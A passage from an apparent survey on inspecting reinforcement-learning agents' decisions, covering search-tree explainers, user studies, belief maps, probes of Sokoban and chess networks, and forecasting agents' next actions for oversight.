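MuZero's values stayed accurate for a while after an imagined game had ended, but the Tug of War agent's values did not. In one tree, the agent ranked a line in which it had already lost above an arguably better one. Lam and colleagues point out that this could count as a fault in how the program builds the tree, since it should have ended the line at the loss. Checking only the learned predictions therefore isn't always enough to find an agent's mistakes.

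Someone who only watched the games could have missed these faults, and so could someone with a log of the agent's purchases and their scores.

Still, the conditions were about as favourable as they could be, because the five users had built the system and its designers had made the states readable. The study had no control group, so we can't tell how many faults the same people would have found without the tree. The users also looked only at lost games, and nobody knows how many faults they missed.

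Their method of choosing which decisions to inspect can also miss mistakes, because it depends on the agent's own estimate of its chances, which may stay steady if the agent doesn't detect the problem. A delivery robot that always underestimates the traffic in a corridor might never show a sudden fall in its estimate for an inspector to investigate.

### Turning a fault into a rule

Most of the faults were easy to describe in general terms, so a program could look for more of them. The team wrote a script to search every tree from six lost games for predictions that a base would regain health. In four of the six games, the agent had predicted such a recovery at its last decision before losing. Some of the predicted recoveries were larger than 10%.

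Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Value*, developed this into a general method. They store the search trees in a database, and a user writes rules that the predictions should never break. A rule can cover a single state, a change from one state to the next, or a symmetry. For example, to test a symmetry between two lanes, the program swaps the lanes, runs the networks again, and checks that the predictions swap as well.

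The agent's developers tried the method on one lost game, with 29 decisions and 103,520 predicted transitions.

| Rule | Violations |
|---|---|
| The enemy's top base can't regain health | 26,540 |
| The agent's top base can't regain health | 2,403 |
| A base has full health if the opposing player has no buildings | 6,311 |
| Immortals need a building that produces them | 663 |
| Banelings need a building that produces them | 2 |

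About a quarter of the transitions broke the first rule, even though the agent won 80% to 90% of its games against a set of other agents. The last two rows also suggest a cause. Banelings are cheaper than immortals and the agent buys them more often, so it has probably had more practice at predicting them.

The counts don't show how many of these errors changed a purchase. Each purchase is scored by the enemy's most damaging reply, so an error that follows a different reply has no effect unless it makes that reply look like the most damaging one. Small errors may also be harmless, as in one example from the interface where the predicted health of a base rises from 1,991 to 1,994 out of 2,000. An engineer could check whether an error mattered by correcting the prediction and recalculating the scores.

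People who didn't build the agent can also write useful rules. Lam and colleagues recruited seven graduate students who had taken a course on reinforcement learning. In a two-hour session that began with a half-hour tutorial, the students wrote 126 rules. Of these, 98 followed from the rules of the game, 12 described things that are usually true, and 16 were wrong, so violations of them would have been false alarms. The agent had broken one student's rule that it can't win in the top lane if its own base there has no health left.

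The method can work with an incomplete set of rules for the environment. Even for a corridor full of carts, an engineer can state that a delivered parcel stays delivered and that the robot's battery doesn't charge while it drives. The method does need readable states, so Lam and colleagues exclude agents such as MuZero.

Rules like these find impossible predictions but miss those that are plausible and wrong. If the robot estimates the chance of a collision at 10% when the true figure at noon is 30%, every state in its tree could still be plausible. To find this error, an engineer would have to compare many predictions with what happened on the robot's trips.

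### What gamers found

Users of a system often know its subject well but have no training in AI. The Oregon State group tested people like this by recruiting strategy game players.

*After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) compared two displays of the same agent playing the same game, using two groups with 22 players in total. One group saw only the possible purchases and their scores, which is roughly what an engineer could log from a value function. The other group could also see the predicted states behind the scores.

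Players with the tree wrote 48 statements that drew on the display, compared with 20 from players with only the scores. They also made nine bug reports, compared with four. All four reports from the scores group questioned the agent's strategy, such as its failure to spend all its money. Players with the tree could also dispute particular predictions.

This is the most direct evidence in these studies that a planning record helps people criticise an agent, but it is limited. Some "bug reports" said that the player found the display confusing, and the researchers didn't check the reports against a list of known faults. Some objections may also have come from misreading the tree. It shows the enemy's most damaging reply, which players sometimes treated as a forecast. The agent's calculation isn't necessarily wrong if the enemy does something else.

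In an earlier test, several players were confident that they could see the agent's long-term plan, although it searched only two steps ahead. A tree can make people overconfident in their interpretation, especially if the display doesn't clearly show where the search stops.

In the comparison, 10 of the 21 players with usable recordings only moved around the display and zoomed in and out, never expanding or rearranging it. About half of the players therefore saw only what the designer had chosen to display first.

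*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger experiment, which measured how many known faults people could find. The researchers gave 65 gamers with no AI training two decisions containing ten faults. All of them saw the same portion of the tree, which showed 5 of the agent's 20 possible purchases. About half followed a procedure called after-action review, which the US Army developed for debriefing soldiers after training. For each part they were shown, this group had to say what was wrong, why it had happened and what they would change before moving on to the next.

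| Average per person | With the review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 23% | 8% |
| Faults found as a share of problems reported | 18% | 12% |

The review clearly helped, but the people who used it also spent more time on the task, which may explain some of the difference. Both groups had the tree, so the experiment measures the value of the review, not of the tree.

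Even with the review, people missed more than three-quarters of the faults, even though the researchers had chosen the decisions, cut down the tree so that all ten faults were visible, and exaggerated some that earlier testers rarely noticed. But the sessions lasted only two hours, and the researchers deliberately didn't define what counted as a problem. The scores in the last row of the table may also be too low, because reporting a real fault that wasn't one of the ten lowered them.

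Players who did well often labelled problems with terms about counting, the game's rules or the AI's predictions. One noticed a total of nine marines when the map had only six. A script can check counts like this in every state, so it makes sense to run scripts first and leave people the problems that need judgement.

Inspectors also have to decide which trees to open. In *Why did my AI agent lose?*, Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues added a timeline of the whole game, with charts of base health, the number of soldiers and the estimated chance of winning. Their example has an imaginary user who notices the estimates starting to swing wildly. In the tree for that decision, the agent's two best purchases differ by a single marine, but the estimated chance of winning is 98.7% for one and 0.5% for the other. The example comes from their trained agent, but they didn't test whether real users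 would find it.

### Asking questions instead of reading the tree

Some researchers have tried to spare people from reading the search tree. *Exploring Explainable Multi-agent MCTS-minimax Hybrids in Board Game Using Process Mining* (Qian, Miller and Zhao, 2025) applies methods for extracting patterns from event logs to explain how teams of agents play checkers. Other researchers let the user ask about a particular decision and have a program find the answer in the tree.

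An, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic*, built a tool of this kind for a bus service that collects passengers on request. A tree search assigns each passenger to a vehicle, and a dispatcher can ask whether the passenger will be picked up on time. The tool turns the question into a logical formula:

AG (estimated pickup time ≤ requested time + allowed delay)

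A means "on every branch" and G means "at every state along it". A program checks the formula against the tree, and templates turn the result into sentences. In one drop-off example, the dispatcher learns that the search simulated about 150 futures and that the passenger was 19 to 27 minutes late in about 10% of them because of stops along the way. If a user asks about a vehicle that the search barely examined, the tool can search further from that choice.

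The logic gives exact answers about the search tree, but the tree can misrepresent the actual risk. The delivery robot's eight simulations at the junction overstated the risk of going left, so the tool would overstate it too. If none of them had included a collision, the tool would report that the route was safe. The tool should therefore state how many simulations its answer is based on.

An and colleagues asked 82 people to rate these written explanations, a map of the vehicles, and a display of the search tree with its states, actions and scores. The written explanations got the highest average ratings for being understandable, satisfying, complete and helpful in judging the planner's reliability. People found the tree less understandable and less satisfying than the map, even though about 60% of them knew at least the basics of this kind of search. Their understanding of the tree didn't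 improve noticeably over the five scenarios.

The survey collected opinions about explanations and didn't test whether respondents could find faults. People may feel better able to judge a planner without judging it more accurately.

*Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a later system that replaces the templates with language models. A language model matches the user's question to one of 26 types and writes the formula. Ordinary code then extracts the evidence from the tree, and a language model writes the answer. In a test of 620 questions, graded by an automatic measure of factual consistency, Llama 3.1 scored 26% on a single attempt by itself and 68% with the logic. The best system scored 72%, so this approach can still give many wrong answers.

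### When the explanation is worse than the record

Kowalski and colleagues generate explanations from extra statistics that some searches keep. One is a move's average result across all simulations, whatever the position, and another is its average result as a reply to a particular move. In Breakthrough, a board game in which pawns race across the board, their program chose a move that averaged about 64% overall, compared with 75% for the next best option. As a reply to the opponent's last move, however, it averaged 86%, compared with 74% for the other option. The program can therefore explain, without expert knowledge of the game, that a usually mediocre move works well here.

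But its wording can also make weak evidence sound strong. In the Gomoku game where it played K12, the program described 89 of the 221 available moves as highly likely wins and another 84 as highly likely losses. It then called the position balanced, which would be wrong if so many moves won. The moves other than K12 averaged only about 16 simulations each, so many of these supposed wins and losses were probably based on only a few results. The statistics were accurate, but the templates that described them didn't account for how little evidence there was.

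Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026) object in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* that logic-based explainers such as LogiEx need experts to redesign the formulas and categories whenever the planning problem changes. In their system, a language model interprets the question and writes an answer from the saved tree, without a formal logic step. The language model can introduce errors of its own. If the tree has too little evidence, the system runs more simulations from the relevant point. An answer based on these extra simulations should make clear that they were run after the decision.

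They tested it on FrozenLake, a small grid world in which an agent tries to cross slippery ice without falling into holes. The language model correctly identified the action in question for 15 of 21 questions. A set of rules, with a person involved, decided correctly every time whether the tree already had enough evidence. Of the 21 final answers, 15 passed all the checks. However, the checks only looked for a mention of the key evidence, such as the chosen action and its risk, so an answer with the wrong number could pass.

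The example answer that Lu and colleagues print has this problem. Asked why the agent went left, the language model writes that going down was rejected partly because of its high risk of 34.1%, but a few lines later it gives that risk as 78.4%. At most one of these figures can be the tree's. The risk of going left was 58.4%, so if the risk of going down was 34.1%, going down was the safer choice and its risk can't explain why the agent rejected it.

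An engineer could avoid this error by having a program copy every number from the tree into the answer, so that the language model writes only the words around them. The language model could still leave things out. Its answer discusses left, down and right, but the agent could also have gone up. A reader can't tell whether the search neglected that action or the language model didn't mention it.

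## Can the missing record be rebuilt for a reactive policy?

An engineer can check a language model's account of a search against the saved tree, but a reactive policy leaves no tree. If the delivery robot's network outputs only "left", there are three ways to try to find out what it expected. The agent can store its expectations while it trains, an engineer can run the finished policy forward in a world model, or researchers can look for a plan in the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output.

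### Storing expectations during training

Yau and colleagues proved that values alone may not reveal the future an agent expects. They have the agent store that future as it learns, in a belief map, H, kept alongside its table of Q values. For each current state and action, H holds a table with an entry for every state and action that could come later. Each entry is the number of times the agent expects to take that later action in that later state, with more distant visits discounted.

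Whenever the agent updates a Q value, it updates the map to match:

H(S, A) ← H(S, A) + α × [1(S, A) + γ × H(S′, a*) − H(S, A)]

Here 1(S, A) is a table with a 1 for the current state and action and zeros everywhere else, and a* is the action with the highest Q value in the next state, S′. The update is Dyna-Q's update rule with 1(S, A), which records the visit, in place of the reward.

The map is consistent with the Q values if

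Σ H(S, A)[x, b] × R(x, b) = Q(S, A)

where the sum runs over all states x and actions b, and R(x, b) is the reward for taking action b in state x. In other words, multiplying the expected visits by their rewards and adding up the results gives back the value. If both tables start at zero, the condition holds at the start because both sides are zero. Each update then moves both sides by the same fraction towards targets that already agree, so the condition continues to hold. The map is therefore an exact breakdown of the agent's value, even when that value is wrong.

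Five imagined transitions led the Dyna-Q robot to choose waiting at the junction, but its table didn't record why. Suppose the robot had also kept a belief map, which matched its Q values at the start. Yau and colleagues gave blackjack separate final states for winning, drawing, losing and going over 21, and the robot's map can likewise have one for each way a trip can end. After the same five transitions, the map would contain these entries.

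| Action | Delivery by short route (+10) | Collision (−20) | Delivery by safe route (+6) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.837 | 0.163 | 0 | 5.11 |
| Right | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6.00 |
| Wait | 0.802 | 0.089 | 0 | 6.24 |

The last row shows that waiting has a high value because the robot expects to go left afterwards. Comparing it with the row for going left shows that this value is out of date. The last row adds up to 0.891 because of discounting, and the collision makes up 10% of that total. In the row for going left, the chance of a collision is 16%. Both rows describe the same corridor, so an inspector can see that the robot hasn't yet updated its estimate for waiting with what it learned about going left.

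Yau and colleagues examined a blackjack agent that stopped taking cards too early. Its belief map revealed that it exaggerated the risk, which a simulation of the agent would have missed. In the position they examined, the player holds 7 and the dealer shows a 5. One more card can't take the hand over 21, so any risk comes from later cards, which an agent that stops early will seldom take. Someone with only the simulation might blame the reward for the agent's caution, when the cause was its limited training data.

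A mismatch between the map and a simulation isn't always a fault. In the pole-balancing task Cart Pole, rerunning the same start always gives the same episode, but the agent's map spreads over many possible futures. Yau and colleagues think this is because the agent sees the state only coarsely, as one of 162 cells.

The map covers every action in the table, including those the agent rejects. In a taxi-driving task, Yau and colleagues compared the maps for the two best actions from one position and found two separate routes that were equally good. In another position, the second-best action would have left the taxi stuck where it was. Such comparisons explain why the agent didn't choose a different action, but the map averages visits across all the futures the agent expects and omits the order of events. The map explains the decision because it accounts exactly for the agent's Q values, but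 editing it wouldn't change the action because the agent consults only those values.

This guarantee fails with deep networks. Their weights start out random, so the map and the values disagree at first, and nothing guarantees that they will agree exactly later. Yau and colleagues still got useful maps from deep networks, but they warn that such a map could attribute the wrong intention to an agent. An engineer can multiply the map by the rewards and compare the result with the Q value, but a wrong map can pass this check. For example, a map might show that going left at the junction ends in a short-route delivery 25% of the time and a safe-route delivery 75% of the time. This gives 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7.0, the correct value for going left, even though the map omits the collision.

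The map's size is another problem. The taxi task has 500 states and 6 actions, or 3,000 state-action pairs, so a full map has 3,000 × 3,000 = 9 million entries. A robot with a camera has far too many possible observations for a full map. Yau and colleagues suggest mapping a small set of human concepts instead, such as a pinned piece in chess. For the robot, someone would have to think of the concept "cart in the corridor" before training began.

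### Running the policy afterwards

Simulation needs no preparation. Suppose an engineer runs the robot's policy 1,000 times from the junction in an accurate simulator. The robot goes left every time, delivers the parcel about 900 times and hits a cart about 100 times. The engineer then forces the robot to go right at the start, and it delivers safely every time. The average rewards are about 7 for left and 6 for right.

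This comparison has the options, outcomes and scores of a planning record, but it didn't exist when the robot chose, and neither would a search that an engineer starts afterwards. The two averages would be the same if the robot had gone right, so they can't be the reason it went left. They may well be a better guide to what will happen than the robot's own expectations.

Sometimes an inspector can't run the policy and can only watch the agent work. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, developed a method for this. A person describes states using simple facts, which for the robot might be "carrying a parcel" or "cart ahead". A program then counts how often the agent takes each action in each described state and records which state follows. The person also proposes goals the agent might have, such as delivering soup in a kitchen, and the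 program calculates how strongly the behaviour points to each one.

The result can show what the agent is probably trying to do and how a particular action helps. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge that attributing intentions to an opaque agent is risky, so they measure how reliable their explanations are. For the robot, the method might correctly identify parcel delivery as the goal. But if two robots drove the same way, the method couldn't distinguish one that had learned about the carts and accepted the risk from one that had never learned about them.

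A search tree produced by running a planner from the state in question may not explain the policy's action. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examines "forgotten" chess puzzles, in which Leela's policy network favours the winning move in its middle layers but outputs a different one. When the search that produces Leela's training targets was run on the same positions, the winning move got the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles, with 93.1% of all visits on average. In almost all of these puzzles, the tree would therefore have supported a move that the network didn't play.

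These puzzles are a selected group of failures, so they don't show how often the search and the network disagree in general. Agreement could be more misleading than disagreement, because the inspector would find reasons for the network's move in the search tree and have no sign that the network might never have computed them.

### A plan inside a Sokoban network

Activations are a better place to look for those reasons because they do lead to the action. The most thoroughly studied example is the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a network that learned Sokoban from rewards alone, without a world model. Sokoban requires foresight because the agent can push boxes but not pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable.

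The DRC's memory has the same layout as the board, and each of the network's three layers stores a set of numbers for every square. The network runs through all three layers three times before each action and carries this memory from one step to the next, which gives it somewhere to store a plan.

Bush and colleagues looked for that plan with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a chosen piece of information from activations. For each square, one probe predicts the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and another predicts the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either probe can also predict "never". The researchers got the training labels by letting the agent finish each level and recording what it did.

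The simplest probes have 160 weights and use only 32 activations for each square, so they are unlikely to be solving the puzzle themselves. The same kind of probe did far worse when given the board instead of the activations. The predictions form connected paths from boxes to targets when drawn on the board.

Bush and colleagues then edited the plan. In levels they built with a short route and a long one, they changed the activations so that the network represented "never" along the short route and a step towards the long one. When they edited the last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of tests involving its own path and 80.6% of those involving a box. Edits of a similar size in random directions succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1%, respectively.

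The plan therefore helps cause the behaviour. Bush and colleagues also describe the agent evaluating its plans. In one level, the network first planned an appealing route for a box, then switched to a longer one when the first turned out to be blocked. When they held the agent still for five steps, giving it 15 extra passes through its layers, the plan predicted its later actions more accurately.

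Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC and tested it on harder, standard levels. They too found a plan that affects behaviour. Their probe predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. By editing the activations, they could change a box's direction as intended in 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% if they counted a success with any alternative direction that didn't obviously trap the box. Edits to the agent's own planned path worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% by the more generous count. Both parts of the plan were readable, but the box moves explained the agent's behaviour much better.

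Taufeeque and colleagues disagree with Bush and colleagues about what the network does with alternative plans. Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several plans, predicting the outcome of each, and choosing the one with the highest value. They saw the network replace one plan with another, but found no sign that it held two at once and compared them. A probe trained to read a value for each plan failed. They conclude, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search in this sense.

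Much of this disagreement is about definitions. If a network keeps a single plan and repairs it when it meets a wall, Bush and colleagues would say that it evaluates plans, but Taufeeque and colleagues would not say that it searches. The interventions of Bush and colleagues show that the plan matters, but their evidence that the network evaluates plans is weaker, because it consists of examples of plans changing. A failed probe is also weak evidence that the network doesn't store values, because it could store them in a form that the probe can't read.

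The timing of the readout also matters. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the agent sometimes walks in a circle before it touches a box, even though every step reduces its reward. When it starts circling, its plan is less accurate than at comparable moments, with an F1 score (a measure that penalises both wrong and missed predictions) of 51% compared with 68%. The plan then improves about 60% faster than usual. An engineer who saved only the plan from the opening step might therefore record one that the agent soon abandoned.

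### How the network drops a route

A later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), examined the network's weights and did find alternatives. It inspected all 96 channels in the DRC's memory, each of which holds one number per square of the board. In 59 of them, a high number on a square means that the agent or a box will leave that square in a particular direction. An engineer can read the plan directly from these channels without training a probe.

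To check this, they stopped groups of channels from carrying information between steps. Doing this to all 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Doing it to a random 37 of the path channels still reduced the share by 41.3%. Edits to the box and agent channels produced the intended action 88.1% of the time, more often than with the earlier probes. Those probes had also given weight to channels that merely tend to be active at the same time as the plan.

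The network builds its plan by extending paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it so another can replace it. This is probably what Bush and colleagues saw when the network switched from the blocked route to a longer one.

The network can represent two possible routes at once. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level where a box could reach its target equally well by going down then right, or right then down. Both routes were visible in the network's channels after its first pass. On the square where the routes split, the two directions suppress each other, and the slightly stronger one won within about two steps. When the researchers cut the connections responsible for this suppression, both routes stayed active.

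This mechanism compares alternatives, which partly reconciles the earlier studies. But the strength of a path's activation isn't a prediction of reward. The agent loses 0.1 reward with every step, yet longer paths don't have weaker activations. The agent tends to choose short routes because they join a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two routes. In the level with two equal routes, the agent chose down because the network's weights happen to be slightly biased towards it. An inspector who read the stronger activation as a higher expected reward would misunderstand the choice.

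The losing route also disappears almost at once. To recover it, an engineer would have to save the activations on every pass, including passes before the agent moves. Even then, 21 of the 96 channels have no clear meaning, in a network with only 1.29 million parameters that plays on a small grid. The main mechanisms did reappear in four more independently trained networks.

### Looking ahead in chess

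Leela's policy network is much larger, with about 109 million parameters. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies it without its search. The paper tests whether the network represents the move it will make after the opponent's reply, using 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker version doesn't.

Leela passes information between squares in every layer but keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could interfere with one square at a time. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the position that altered the best move, then copied the activations for a single square from the altered position into the original. In one middle layer, copying the activations for the square where the follow-up move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, equivalent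 to a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect among ordinary squares averaged 0.55.

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to predict where the follow-up move would land. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network. The probe shows that the network contains this information, and the copying experiment shows that the network uses it. They point out that they studied only the best line of play in each puzzle and didn't test whether Leela compares it with others.

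In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) tested whether a policy without search can represent an option it doesn't take. He used 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each with its own follow-up, where Leela gave each first move about a 50% chance. Interfering with the landing square of one line's follow-up often made Leela more likely to choose the other line's first move. We would expect this if both continuations were influencing the choice, and it is some of the best evidence that such a policy can represent an option it doesn't take.

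Cruz also found traces of moves further ahead. His probes could decode the seventh move of a line, counting both players' moves, better than chance but not well. The evidence for the opponent's replies was weaker. Probes found some information about them, but interfering with their squares had no significant direct effect. A reconstructed line would therefore be weakest on Leela's predictions of the opponent's replies, which is where a chess player most wants detail. Cruz adds that he can't rule out that Leela uses sophisticated pattern matching instead of planning.

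The forgotten puzzles show that even a genuine plan may not decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues on 8,648 of these puzzles, in which Leela played the wrong move. Probes could still read the winning side's follow-up with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solved, and interfering with the look-ahead still lowered the winning move's probability. The network had therefore found the right continuation and was using it.

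The cause seems to be a preference for safety in the last layers. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and the network usually replaced the winning move with a quiet one. Adjusting the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats led it to solve 71.7% of the puzzles. An inspector could find the winning plan, confirm that it has a causal effect, and still wrongly give it as the reason for the move the network played.

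The study's method for reading the middle layers does recover one kind of rejected option. It skips the remaining layers and turns a middle layer's activations into move probabilities, so an engineer can see which move was ahead at each stage. In a forgotten puzzle, the engineer can see the winning move ahead before the network dropped it. But not every early favourite is an option that the network examined, and some look more like the products of rules of thumb than of planning. In one puzzle, the leading move changed from a capture to a check and then to a quiet rook move, all losing, before the network settled on the right one.

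Other researchers look for concepts instead of moves. *Chessformer* breaks the activations of a chess network called Maia-3 into 8,192 features, many of which correspond to tactics such as forks and pins, and identifies the squares involved. According to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), Poupart (2024) used a related technique on Leela to analyse features associated with good and bad lines of play. Such features could help explain why a network favoured a move, though detecting a fork is not the same as predicting what happens next.

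### Why rejected options are the hardest part

Each method restores different parts of a planning record.

| Part of the record | Belief map | Simulation afterwards | Reading activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options compared | All actions in the table, whether or not the agent compared them | Any action the engineer tries | The chosen plan, and sometimes a close rival |
| Predicted outcomes | The agent's expected visits, without their order | The simulator's predictions, not the agent's | Planned moves, with less about their consequences |
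| Scores | Q values, with an exact breakdown for tables | New scores that had no part in the choice | Strengths of activation, which may not measure reward |
| Selection rule | Already available: usually the highest Q value | None | Partly known for one Sokoban network |

For an agent small enough to use a table, the belief map is the best of these, if someone kept one. If not, an engineer could probably build it later by replaying a complete log of the training updates. For a deep network, only the activations can show what led to a particular action, and they reveal far more about the chosen action than about the alternatives.

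This is partly because an agent never carries out a plan it rejects, so there is no later behaviour to compare with a probe's output. Bush and colleagues could train their probes because the rest of each level showed what the agent had been planning. Cruz and *Path Channels* avoided the problem with rejected plans by choosing positions with two almost equally good options, where a rejected option is most likely to leave a trace.

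Safety inspectors will often care about the opposite case, in which the agent immediately dismissed a good option. Suppose the robot's network gives left a probability of 98% and right 2%, and a probe finds no trace of a trip down the right-hand corridor. The network may never have represented that trip, or it may have represented it in a form the probe can't read. In a search tree, a visit count of zero would show that the planner never tried going right.

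## Which design makes an agent's next actions easier to predict?

A visit count helps explain a decision an agent has already made, but a person supervising a robot may care more about what it will do in the next few seconds, while there is still time to stop it. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give the example of a self-driving car about to run a red light. They tested whether planners or agents without an explicit planner are easier to predict, and believe theirs was the first formal comparison. There doesn't seem to be a published replication, though later research extends parts of their work.

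### Forecasting five moves of Sokoban

Chung and colleagues trained four kinds of agent on Sokoban for 25 million steps each. MuZero and Thinker plan at every decision. The third agent, the DRC, has no world model. The fourth, IMPALA, uses a popular method that trains a network on rewards alone, and the researchers classed it as non-planning. Two of the three researchers had helped to create Thinker.

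A separate network, the predictor, then forecast each agent's next five actions. A forecast counted as correct only if all five actions were right. In a second task, the researchers coloured a random empty square blue, which had no effect on the puzzle, and the predictor forecast whether the agent would stand on that square within five steps.

The predictor always received the current board and the action the agent had just chosen. The researchers then added part of the agent's internal computation to these inputs.

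| Agent | Extra information for the predictor |
|---|---|
| MuZero | The most-visited rollout from its search |
| Thinker | All its rollouts and its summaries of the tree |
| DRC | The contents of its memory at each internal pass |
| IMPALA | The activations of its last convolutional layer |

After training on 50,000 steps of play, the predictor got all five of MuZero's actions right 40% of the time without the rollout and 87% of the time with it. If mistakes on the five moves were independent, those figures would correspond to about 83% and 97% accuracy per move. Thinker's rollouts helped by a similar amount. MuZero searches again after every move and could change its plan, so the high accuracy with the rollout suggests that it usually stays close to the plan.

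Even at 87% accuracy, about one forecast in eight contains a mistake. Chung and colleagues warn that a false alarm could lead someone to shut down an agent that wasn't going to do anything unsafe.

Activations helped much less. The paper calls the improvement moderate for both the DRC and IMPALA, but Chung and colleagues call IMPALA's "minimal" in slides presenting the work. The researchers left open whether the activations contain a plan or just describe the board in a form that is easier for the predictor to learn from.

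Bush and colleagues later found a plan inside the DRC that affects its behaviour. But they trained their DRC for 250 million steps, ten times as long as the earlier agent, so the earlier agent's plan may have been less developed. They also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent built from a residual network, which lacks the DRC's memory. IMPALA's "non-planning" label is therefore an assumption about the method, and nobody had checked it by looking inside this network.

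A language model's activations can also be a poor guide to its actions beyond the next one. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used probes to predict the moves of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, from its activations as it moved around a grid. The best probe predicted the next move 66% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. The best result for predicting all of the next five moves was 7.3%, compared with 0.1% by guessing. The one-move result came from activations recorded after the model had reasoned in writing, while the five-move result came from activations recorded before. Reasoning seems to have made the next move easier to predict from the activations and the longer route harder.

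On the blue-square task, rollouts improved the forecasts for MuZero and Thinker, while activations didn't help for the DRC or IMPALA. Chung and colleagues think the DRC and IMPALA agents ignored the square because it had no effect on their reward.

The researchers gave all the agents the same type of world model, taken from Thinker, and trained it to reproduce the whole board by penalising differences between its predicted picture and the real one. The penalty didn't reduce the agents' scores. Standard MuZero has no such penalty, so its model could leave out the blue square. The planners' advantage on this task therefore comes largely from how the researchers trained the model. The planners' actions would probably still be easier to predict if the model's states were unreadable, because a rollout lists the planned actions.

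### Simulation beat the plans

Chung and colleagues also tried simulating the behavior of the DRC and IMPALA agents. They trained a world model alongside each agent, but the agent never used it to choose actions. After training, they ran the agent's policy in this model for five steps and gave the predictor the resulting rollout instead of the activations.

Simulation then reversed the order of the results, predicting the DRC and IMPALA better than the plans had predicted MuZero and Thinker. It also predicted visits to the blue square very well.

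This makes sense in Sokoban because MuZero may change its plan at the next search, whereas a simulation runs the actual policy. The agents in this study always took their most probable action, and standard Sokoban has no chance events, so a perfect simulation would give the next five actions exactly. In their slides, Chung and colleagues compare reading a plan to recording an animal's brain activity, and simulation to putting the animal in a "matrix-like" environment and watching it.

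The comparison was slightly uneven because the researchers didn't simulate the planners. This was mainly because the planners already contained rollouts, and because a simulated planner has to look ahead again from each imagined state. Forecasting five steps would then need a model that can run for ten, and they wanted every agent's model to run for only five.

With a good enough model, simulation might predict MuZero's actions as well as it predicts DRC's. Simulating MuZero would take far more computation, because each of the five imagined steps would need its own search of 100 simulations. The reversal is good evidence that agents without an explicit planner are easy to simulate, but weaker evidence that their behaviour is inherently more predictable.

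### When the world model is poor

Few real environments are as easy to model as Sokoban, so Chung and colleagues repeated the tests under three conditions that made the model's predictions worse.

| Change | Effect on the model's pictures in one example |
|---|---|
| A world model with a quarter as many channels in its main part | A box goes through a wall, and the blue square disappears |
| A 25% chance that any action does nothing | The agent's figure gradually fades |
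| A displayed position up to one step from the agent's true position | The agent's figure is missing |

In the second condition, only 24% of five-step sequences (0.75⁵) include no failed action. The world model predicts a single outcome for each action, so most simulations would be wrong in at least one step.

Action forecasts generally lost less accuracy when they used the planners' plans than when they used simulation. A search can choose sensible moves even when its predicted boards are wrong, as when MuZero predicted impossible Gomoku positions. A simulated policy has to react to those boards, and it may behave strangely if they are unlike any it saw in training. According to the slides, the planners had also learned to act with an imperfect model, unlike the other agents.

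The results for the blue square were mixed. Knowing where the agent plans to go doesn't help much if the model no longer tracks the position of the square or the agent.

These tests provide only limited support for plans. They mainly compare drops in accuracy, and simulation started out more accurate, so the smaller drop for plans doesn't prove that they ended up more accurate. The tests also used only one trained agent of each kind, compared with three in the main experiment. All the agents played badly when their displayed position was unreliable, so the results from that condition are a poor guide to competent agents.

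Still, the pattern is plausible. If an engineer had an accurate simulator of the warehouse where the delivery robot worked, they could forecast its turns by running its policy in the simulator. In a hospital where people keep moving the carts, a planner's own rollouts might predict its turns better.

### Would Dreamer be as easy to forecast?

None of the four agents is a pure background planner, so applying the results to Dreamer takes an argument.

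The finding about simulation should also apply to Dreamer, because it too acts without look-ahead. Dreamer may even be easier to simulate. Chung and colleagues point out that a simulation has to produce the same kind of input that the policy normally receives, and Dreamer's world model already produces the latent states that its policy takes as input. An engineer could run the policy and world model together and record the actions without generating images, although forecasting an event such as a collision would require some way to detect it in the latent states.

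Dreamer's policy also learned inside that model, so the imagined states would resemble those it trained on. This might make the simulation more stable than the DRC's when the model is poor, but it would not correct the model's errors. If the model underestimates the number of carts in the left-hand corridor, the simulation will too. The engineer would do better to check the forecasts using a separately trained model.

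It is less clear whether Dreamer's activations would help a predictor more than IMPALA's did. Dreamer's latent states may contain more information about the future because they come from a model trained to predict what happens next, but the comparison doesn't test this.

### Simulating real robots

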